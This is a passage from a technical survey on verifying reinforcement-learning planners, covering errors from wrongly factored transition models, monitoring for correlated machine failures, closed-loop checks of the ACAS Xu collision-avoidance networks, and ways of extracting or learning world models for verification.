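[P(s' | s, a) − ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ' | s, a)] + [∏ᵢ P(xᵢ' | s, a) − ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ' | parents of xᵢ)]

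The first bracket is the error from correlated transitions, such as shared shocks, and the second is the error from missing parents. In the two-machine example, all the error is in the first bracket, so making every present variable a parent of every other would not improve that model.

Lu and colleagues prove that the error in the learned values is at most ε plus a bias. More data reduces ε but not the bias, which depends only on the structure. In one experiment, they used a system with four variables of five values each that doesn't factor exactly. Over 200 trials, they compared a model with four separate components, a model with two, and a flat model. The four-component model was the most accurate with few samples, the two-component model with more, and the flat model with the most.

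On the ring, the regret bounds in the section on estimation suggest that a flat learner needs about 141 times as much data as a factored one, so with equal data its sampling error is about 12 times as large. If a wrong graph adds a fixed bias b to the factored learner's error, a rough calculation puts the point where the flat learner becomes more accurate at a flat error of about 1.1b. Until then, a reward-maximising agent can reasonably use the wrong graph, because it gives the better estimate. The wrong graph is still a problem for a verifier, because a confidence interval computed from the small tables covers their sampling error ε but not b.

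The practical example of Lu and colleagues is a wind farm with a battery. The state consists of the wind power, the electricity price and the battery's charge, and the action is how much to charge or discharge. Wind has some influence on the price, but a weaker one than the previous price, so they drop it:

P(next state | state, action) ≈ P(wind' | wind) × P(price' | price) × P(charge' | charge, action)

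Lu and colleagues compared a factored learner with a flat one on a wind-farm problem with 10,000 combinations of state and action. They gave each learner 60,000 data points, about a year's worth from a wind farm. Over 3,000 time slots, the factored learner's penalties for mismatches between supply and demand were 19.3% lower than the flat learner's. Spread evenly, the data gave the flat learner six observations per combination, so it had little chance of estimating the transitions well. The result is good evidence that approximate structure can lower average penalties when data are scarce.

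Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulated a similar wind farm in which moving the wind from the middle of its range to either end shifts the next price by a quarter of a standard deviation. This shift is a total variation distance of about 0.10, for which the event bound allows an error of 0.92 over the 24-hour horizon. One of Rawat's learners kept a separate value table for each variable and added their values. Where dynamic programming on a coarse grid finished in the time allowed, this learner earned about 2 to 3% less, and a neural network came within 1%. The factored learner isn't the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, and Rawat told it in advance which variables affected the reward. Still, the loss from a simplified structure can be far smaller than the worst-case bound, at least for average reward.

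### Which distance the bound needs

The bias in Lu and colleagues' theorem has the same form as the value bound above, plus a term for errors in the reward. In their preprint, however, they measure the transition error by the largest difference in the probability of any single next state. Rawat uses the same measure when restating the theorem from the 2025 paper, and stresses in a footnote that it isn't a total variation distance. With this measure, the bound appears to be false.

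In a simple example, two variables each have 100 possible values. At every step they both jump to the same new value, chosen uniformly at random, and the agent earns 1 whenever they agree. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted reward from all future steps is 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. A model that treats the variables as independent gets each one's distribution exactly right, but in that model they agree only one time in 100. It therefore predicts a discounted future reward of 0.09, an error of 8.91.

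Each of the 100 matching pairs has probability 0.01 in the real system, while every pair has probability 0.0001 in the model. The largest pointwise gap is 0.0099, so the formula bounds the error at 0.9 × 0.0099 / 0.01 = 0.891, a tenth of the actual error. With 1,000 values per variable, the bound falls to 0.09 while the actual error rises to 8.99. The reward term can't account for the difference, because the theorem allows a reward component that covers both variables and so represents the reward exactly.

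The preprint's proof seems to go wrong in its last step. The proof multiplies the largest possible value by a norm of the difference between the two sets of transition probabilities. This is correct if the norm sums the differences over all next states, but the last step replaces that sum with the largest single difference. In the example, 100 differences of 0.0099 contribute to the error, but the formula counts only one.

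Total variation distance adds them up, which gives d = 0.99. The bound is then 89.1, which is true but useless, since the value can't exceed 10. The finer version gives 8.99, very close to the actual 8.91. The correction doesn't affect how the theorem treats sampling error, so the tradeoff between bias and data remains. But the bias can be much larger than you would expect from the pointwise gap.

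According to Rawat's table, keeping the bias below 0.01 requires a transition error of at most about 0.00011 for γ = 0.9 and 0.000001 for γ = 0.99. These limits are correct if the error is measured as total variation distance, but they are then much harder to satisfy than limits on the pointwise gap. Rawat's example has 100 variables with ten values each, which gives 10¹⁰⁰ states. Two distributions over that many states could differ by far less than one in a million at every state and still have almost nothing in common.

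Control theorists also use total variation for this purpose. In *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel study policies designed for an incorrect model and applied to the true system. They establish continuity under mild assumptions when the model approaches the true system in total variation. For weaker kinds of convergence, they need further restrictions on the dynamics and on what the controller observes.

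### Adding the missing dependence

The most direct remedy is to put the shared cause into the model. For the two machines, the modeller adds a variable for the power supply and makes it a parent of both. Once the state of the supply is fixed, the machines' failures are independent again, and PRISM would report the correct 87%. The supply has to affect the machines within the same step, but a PRISM module can read only the current values of other modules' variables. The modeller therefore has to split each step in two, drawing the state of the supply first and the machines' conditions second.

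In the ring, this adds one number to the model if a power cut always takes down all ten machines. If some machines can survive a cut, each machine's table doubles from 8 rows to 16, and the model grows from 80 numbers to 161. Data for the new rows also accumulates slowly: if a cut happens in one step out of 500, collecting a hundred observations of a single new row takes at least 50,000 steps.

Each added parent makes tables grow faster when variables have more values. In Rawat's example, each variable has ten values and there are two actions. The tables have 2,000 parent-and-action settings in total if each variable has one parent, 20,000 with two parents, and 200 million with six. An engineer can't add every suspected dependence to a system like that.

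When the log doesn't record the shared cause, the engineer can add an arrow from machine 1's next condition to machine 2's, as with the office robot's coffee and mail. Machine 2 fails with probability 0.206 if machine 1 fails in the same step, and with probability 0.0080 otherwise. This works well for two machines, but with ten machines and an arbitrary pattern of joint failures, the last machine's table would need a row for every combination of the other nine machines' conditions.

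Alternatively, the engineer can assume an unseen shared power supply and infer its failure rate from how often the machines fail together. With only two machines, the engineer can't test this assumption. The four outcomes have three free probabilities, and the model has three unknowns: the rate of power cuts and each machine's own failure rate. The model can therefore fit almost any positive correlation perfectly. With three machines, there are seven free probabilities and only four unknowns, so the engineer can test the assumption.

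An unseen cause that lasts for many steps, such as a failing cooling system, is harder to handle. The machines' current conditions are then not enough to predict the next step, so the planner has to estimate the hidden condition from the history.

Another option is to give each machine its own power supply with the same failure rate. The independence assumption then holds for power failures, and the original 9.5% is correct.

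### Widening the uncertainty set

An engineer who suspects a shared cause but can't describe it may prefer a larger uncertainty set, but widening the intervals for the separate machines is a poor way to get one. Schnitzer and colleagues' sets contain only products of the variables' distributions, so for two machines the joint failure probability can't exceed the product of the two upper limits. To include the true joint probability of 0.00206, both limits would have to be about 4.5%, although the failure rate in the log is near 1%. The looser relaxations allow some correlated distributions, but interval arithmetic still caps the joint failure probability at the product of the upper limits.

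The engineer has to allow correlation explicitly. One way is to keep each machine's failure rate at 0.01 and let the joint failure probability exceed 0.0001 by a chosen margin:

| Extra probability of joint failure per step | Worst-case chance of an outage in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 18% |
| 0.0005 | 45% |
| 0.001 | 67% |
| 0.00196 (the actual power cuts) | 87% |
| 0.0099 (the machines always fail together) | 99.996% |

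The last row makes no assumption about dependence, and its guarantee is useless, as is the one for the ring. When all ten machines are working and none is rebooted, the chance that four or more are down at the next step is 0.10% if failures are independent. If we know only that each machine has a 5% chance of failing, the best possible upper bound is 12.5%, because failures could come in groups of exactly four.

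Data on joint failures can support a margin between these extremes. If a log of 5,000 steps has no joint failures, the joint failure probability is below 0.0006 with 95% confidence, and the chance of an outage in 1,000 steps is below 45%. A log of 50,000 steps with five joint failures, the number expected if the machines are independent, lowers that limit to 19%. So even when the machines are independent, an engineer who doesn't assume it needs a log ten times as long to get a limit that is still twice the original 9.5%.

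Dropping the independence assumption simplifies one part of the calculation. The set of all joint distributions with given failure rates is convex, so a linear program can find the worst case without the vertex enumeration or envelopes that product distributions require. But the program needs a variable for every joint outcome, or 1,024 variables for the ring at each state and action.

### Monitoring joint events and falling back

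A system may also develop a shared cause of failure after deployment, for example when someone moves both machines to the same rack. A monitor can check for this by counting joint failures. Suppose it counts over windows of 5,000 steps and raises an alarm at the third joint failure in a window. If the machines are independent, 1.4% of windows produce a false alarm, or about one every 350,000 steps. With the shared power supply, the monitor misses the problem in 0.2% of windows.

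Watching many pairs requires a higher threshold. Ten machines that each fail 1% of the time form 45 pairs, so a threshold of three could give false alarms in more than half of all windows. Raising it to five keeps false alarms across all pairs below 1% of windows, and the monitor still detects a shared supply between any given pair 98% of the time. To detect causes that affect the whole system, the monitor can count how many machines fail in the same step. In the ring, starting from ten working machines, six or more should fail together only about once in 363,000 steps, so one such step is strong evidence of a shared cause.

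Each time both machines fail together, the service goes down. The alarm comes only at the third joint failure, after about 1,450 steps on average. Even a monitor that reacts to the first joint failure can't lower the 87% chance of having one.

Monitoring is more useful when the dependence becomes visible before the property fails. The ring allows three failures, so a cause that takes down two machines at a time will often appear in the log without violating the limit. The engineer can also monitor the cause directly, such as dips in the supply voltage that both machines survive, but only if someone has thought of that cause.

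After an alarm, the system needs a fallback. Simão and Spaan's learner returns to the old policy when it lacks data, and a running system can switch to a simpler policy that relies on fewer assumptions. In the ring example, the fallback might call in a second technician so that two machines can be rebooted per step. In the two-machine example, it might start a third machine elsewhere. If the third machine has its own power supply and also fails 1% of the time, the chance that all three fail together within 1,000 steps is about 2%, even though the first two still share power cuts.

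False alarms reduce reward only slightly. If each one means 500 steps under a fallback that earns half the usual reward, the average loss is about 0.07%. Keeping the fallback available can reduce performance more. In the car platoon, for example, the cars must always keep larger gaps so that braking stays safe. A third machine that someone later plugs into the same power supply gives no protection against a power cut, although the risk would be 0.1% in a model with three independent machines.

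## Verifying an end-to-end planner without a factored model

An end-to-end planner is built without a graph, so there is no risk of the graph being wrong. The verifier starts from the trained network and whatever model of its environment exists, if any.

### Checking single decisions

The step-wise checks described in the first section require only the network. One such check is whether a robot ever chooses "go forward" within a region of inputs that represent an obstacle directly ahead. Marzari and colleagues describe two ways to run this check.

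One method is to have a solver search the region for an input where the network makes the forbidden choice. The solver returns either a failure to study or a proof that the region contains none. The problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the solver's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The other is to propagate bounds through the network layer by layer. Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, and its score for braking exceeds its score for accelerating by

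ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) + 0.5

The first neuron lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference is at least 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that the network always brakes. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's lowest value, at x = −1, with the second neuron's highest, at x = 1. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0, the same calculation gives at least 0.5 on each half, which proves the property. A large network may need exponentially many splits.

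In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues compare, bound-propagation tools start to outperform exact solvers as the number of properties grows. Other tools map all the inputs that lead to a forbidden choice, which helps an engineer decide where to retrain. On one aircraft benchmark, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of the same set in 0.3 seconds. The sampled map can't prove safety because it omits almost a tenth of the unsafe inputs.

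None of this shows that a long run is safe. According to Marzari and colleagues, multi-step methods need transition dynamics that are known or can be conservatively approximated. Even then, the bounds loosen with every step, and the field has no standard benchmarks for these methods.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows the difference between the two kinds of check. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) describes how its designers modelled encounters as an MDP, solved it by dynamic programming and stored the policy in a large table. Researchers then compressed the table about 1,000-fold into 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Every second, one of the networks receives the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft and outputs a command for a weak or strong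 turn to either side, or for no turn.

Many researchers have since proved properties of these networks' single decisions, for example that the system orders a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) puts the number of verified safety properties at about 50. These properties don't guarantee that the aircraft stay apart, because the system can change its order a second later and the outcome also depends on how the aircraft move.

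Bak and Tran therefore checked the closed loop, with assumptions that favoured the system. They assumed that sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every order at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. They rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks, so each network behaved like a finite table. They worked backwards from near-collisions, where the two aircraft are at the same altitude and within 500 feet of each other horizontally, to see whether any path led there from beyond the system's range of about ten nautical miles.

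They found such paths within a minute, and the original networks, without rounding, also failed in those encounters. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back. In another, the system switched from ordering a weak left turn to ordering a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder wrapped from −π to π, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

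Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in 32 minutes when they restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. At 964 feet per second, they found a failure in the original networks during an encounter where the aircraft were losing vertical separation. Random simulation would probably have missed this failure, because in 150 million simulated encounters of that type, the own aircraft's highest speed in any unsafe case was 343 feet per second.

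The proof covers the rounded controller, so an operator who wants the guarantee has to fly that version. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so some of the faults may come from the original table. Their program only had to run the networks. An earlier method, which analysed smaller networks in a simpler version of the system with both speeds fixed, took 227 hours of processor time. Bak and Tran's program took 61 seconds at the same speeds, which is at most about two hours of processor time on their 128-processor machine. But it also needed equations for the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft.

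With such equations, checks of single decisions can together even provide a long-run guarantee. In a simplified two-dimensional game, Genin and colleagues used the equations to find the critical states, where the aircraft can avoid a collision only by taking a suitable action now. As with a shield, a network that chooses such an action in every critical state never collides. They divided the state space into 23.2 million cells, of which 185,000 were critical. For a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, a solver proved only 21,400 of the critical cells safe and found a counterexample in over 90% of the others. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters reached a critical cell, so ordinary testing would reveal little about the network's behaviour there.

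### Policies with memory

Many agents that see only part of their surroundings use recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions, depending on the history. A verifier has to consider every hidden state that some history can produce and exclude the rest.

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) estimate this set from data. They record the hidden states that arise at each location during training and train a classifier to recognise them. They then draw hidden states at random, keep those the classifier accepts, and count how many lead to a forbidden action. For three grids, the table gives the share of hidden states from which an agent steers into an obstacle. The exact calculation uses the same classifier.

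| Grid | Exact calculation | Random hidden states, unfiltered | Random hidden states, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% in 0.03 s |
| 8 × 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% in 0.02 s |
| 16 × 16 | no result in 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% in 0.02 s |

The filter matters because most of the failures in the unfiltered column come from hidden states that can't occur. But the stated margin for the largest grid, 2.61 percentage points at 99% confidence, looks too small. The classifier was wrong in 1.64% of its test cases and accepted only 12.7% of the random states. If it was wrong equally often on the random states, and every error was rejecting a feasible state that led to a collision, the true collision share would be about 12%. The percentages also don't weight hidden states by how often they occur, so they aren't the probability of a collision during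 a run.

### What MuZero's model predicts

A planner like MuZero contains a learned model, which could serve as the missing model of the environment if it were accurate enough. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested its accuracy. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards each agent's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the actual rewards.

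For an agent's own policy, the errors were close to zero over short sequences and grew steadily with length, up to the ten steps used in training (five for Breakout). They were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training very inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later.

MuZero's search normally favours actions that its policy network recommends. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. They concluded that the policy network both speeds up the search and keeps it where the model is accurate.

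This design is reasonable for an agent that has to play well, but it makes the model poor evidence for a verifier. Robust planning and searching for faults both depend on evaluating actions that the trained policy would avoid, and the model's predictions are worst for those actions. Even if the verifier considers only the agent's own policy, ten steps is far short of the 200 in the ring's safety property.

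The model may also omit information that the property depends on, because MuZero trains it only to predict rewards, values and policies. In the example of the two machines that share a power supply, accurate reward predictions don't show that the model has the right probability of both machines failing together.

An engineer can train a second network, called a probe, to read the machines' conditions from the latent state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it can then be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe or in both together.

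Training inside a latent model raises a similar concern. *Predicting Consequences and Reinforcing Navigation Policies with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a navigation policy that first imitates recorded behaviour and then improves inside a model learned from images, without further real-world interaction. The second stage is meant to find better actions than those in the recordings. If the model has the same weakness as MuZero's, its predictions will be least reliable for those better actions.

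### Distilling an agent into a small MDP

A verifier can train a new latent model instead of trusting the agent's own. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) introduced a method for learning an MDP small enough for a model checker. An encoder maps each real state to one of finitely many latent states. Training fits the transition probabilities and rewards between latent states, along with a simpler policy that imitates the original. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) made this up to ten times faster by including the error bounds in the training objective. The simpler policies performed as well as the originals, and sometimes better, and the researchers could check properties such as the time to failure.

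The main bound uses two errors, which an engineer can estimate from samples. L_R is the average error in the predicted reward, and L_P is the average distance between the next latent state that the model predicts and the one that the environment produces. Averaged over the states that the simpler policy visits, the real and latent systems differ in their discounted behaviour by at most

(L_R + γL_P) / (1 − γ)

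With exact rewards, L_P = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.099, so a discounted failure probability from the latent model could be wrong by almost ten percentage points on average.

The guarantee is much weaker for individual states. Bounding the difference between two real states that share a latent state requires multiplying the bound by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ is the share of time the policy spends in each state. If the policy visits each of them once in 10,000 steps, the multiplier is 20,000 and the bound rises to nearly 2,000, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare states, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

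The method requires less prior knowledge than a factored model, because nobody has to list each variable's parents. But the encoder must preserve the labels used in the property, so it can't map a state with three failed machines and a state with four to the same latent state. Someone must therefore be able to count the failed machines. The guarantee applies to the simpler policy, so the user has to deploy that policy.

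*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* describes current estimates of such errors as conservative and often static. In its example, a delivery robot trained mostly in a main corridor finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts use the shortcut. An average error measured in the corridor would not reveal this danger.

### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

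Zhu notes that a policy without a separate model can still contain one implicitly. Richens and colleagues prove this for agents that can pursue many goals, and show how to recover the model by asking the agent to choose between goals. The method doesn't need access to the network's weights.

Suppose a verifier wants to know the probability p that action a in state s leads to state s'. The verifier gives the agent a goal that can be satisfied in two ways: the agent can start with one action and then see the transition at most k times in n attempts, or start with a different action and see it more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely option, so its first action shows which outcome is more likely. The verifier repeats this with different values of k. If the agent's choice switches at around k = 30 with n = 100, then p is about 0.3.

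Let δ be the agent's worst failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The error in the estimate is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With δ = 0.1, estimating a probability of 0.05 to within 0.01 requires an agent that can handle goals with n = 1,057. Estimating a probability of 0.001 to within 0.0001 requires n to be about 222,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent may not have learned rare transitions at all. They also prove that nobody can extract transition probabilities from an agent that only optimises the immediate next step.

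A version of the method was tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. This is encouraging, but an environment with 20 states is small enough to measure directly.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they only partly observe. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody should expect an agent to be competent everywhere, and certifies one transition at a time. For p = 0.05, n = 50 and an agent that handles the relevant goals perfectly, its error bound is about 0.01, compared with 0.044 from the formula above. However, its algorithm takes the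 true probability as an input and issues a certificate if that probability lies within the range implied by the agent's choices. An engineer can therefore use it to audit an agent against a known model, but not to discover an unknown one.

All three methods require someone to write goals in terms of the environment's states, so they don't remove the need to describe those states. They also recover a flat model one entry at a time. For the ring, that model has over eleven million entries, and each would need its own series of queries. The ring's administrator was trained only to keep machines running, so it would not be able to interpret the queries.

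### Models that learn objects from data

A model can also learn to split its input into parts. Object-centric world models represent a scene as a set of slots, each a list of numbers that should describe one object. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), a pretrained network extracts the slots from an image, other networks predict how the slots will change, and a tree search chooses the actions.

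*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes such models as easier to interpret and better at handling new combinations of objects. It also cautions that they scale poorly, because the number of pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of objects, and that they assume a scene divides cleanly into separate things.

Slots give a verifier only part of what a factored model provides. If every slot can influence every other, ten machines have 90 possible influences between them, of which the ring has only ten. A model that allows all 90 gives the verifier no short lists of parents to use. The slots are also unlabeled, so someone has to establish which slot represents machine 4, and that it still does when the picture changes.

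Few experiments compare factored and unfactored models directly. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) does so for planning from images. Its object-centric model represents a scene as a set of slots, each meant to capture one object. Plans succeeded more often when the slots matched the real objects better, though the gains levelled off once the match was good. A model with accurate slots coped better with unfamiliar conditions than a whole-scene model trained end to end. But another whole-scene model, built on pretrained visual features like those in the object-centric model, was comparably robust. Part of the advantage therefore seems to come from the pretraining rather than the division into objects.

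Pretraining also complicates claims that object-based agents need less data. *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier agents that needed many episodes of random exploration, human supervision or outside datasets to learn their objects, and a fair comparison has to include that data. The savings that Simão and Spaan measured need no such adjustment, because their variables were already separate columns in a log.

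Final performance can favour either approach, as the car platoon and the chemical plant showed for agents with and without local shields.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can write the world model as a program. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains that this is appealing because people can then inspect, replay and verify the program without using the language model again.

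*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four predicted every tested transition correctly. Combined with a tree search, the Connect Four program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves directly. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) compares ways for a planner to predict the next state. A planner that looked three steps ahead using a verified program scored 7.5, the same as with the true environment, and took 0.03 seconds per episode. A simple reactive rule scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted the next states, the planner scored 0.0 and took 86 seconds per episode. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the language-model planner looked only two steps ahead and treated any reply it couldn't parse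 as "nothing changes". The paper doesn't separate those replies from wrong predictions, so the score of 0.0 is weak evidence about how well language models predict.

Testing a program on recorded transitions bounds its error rate only on similar transitions. A planner may visit states that the recordings don't include, and the test doesn't bound the program's error rate in those states.

These examples have clear rules, but *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) applies the idea to recorded visual environments. A language model proposes six programs with different forms, an optimiser fits each program's constants to the data, and the system keeps the program with the lowest error on held-out recordings. The paper contrasts this with latent models, which plan well but have no readable rule that a person could correct when a prediction is wrong.

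*Foundation World Models* proposes having language models write PRISM programs. A language model can make the same mistakes as an engineer writing down the structure by hand. Its program may fit the data but still leave out a parent or a shared power supply. The omission is at least visible, because the program's conditions list each variable's parents. An engineer could then test for missing parents and shared shocks as they would in a handwritten model.

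### When nobody can name the variables

Some environments have no obvious list of variables. A camera image has millions of pixel values, and the objects they show change from scene to scene. The meaning of a sentence doesn't divide into a fixed set of variables that each depend on only a few others. An agent that does office work on a computer may open any website, and a complete model would have to include how each site responds.

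Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, relate this to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that methods which scale with data and computing power tend to outperform those that build in human knowledge. They add that the complexity that makes such robot policies useful also makes them hard to trust.

End-to-end training also avoids some errors caused by badly chosen variables. In Simão's steel plant, for example, a network that received the full history could learn to use the time since the last launch even if no one had realised it matters.

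A safety property may need only a few named variables even when the environment has too many to list. For example, the rule "Never submit a payment above $500 without approval" concerns the amount, the approval and one type of action. An engineer can enforce it without modelling any websites by putting a filter between the agent and the payment system, as long as every payment passes through the filter.

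A property about consequences, such as "the customer receives the right item", also depends on how the website and the seller respond. Without a model of them, the evidence must come from trial runs, and any bound on the failure rate holds only for the mix of websites and requests in those trials.
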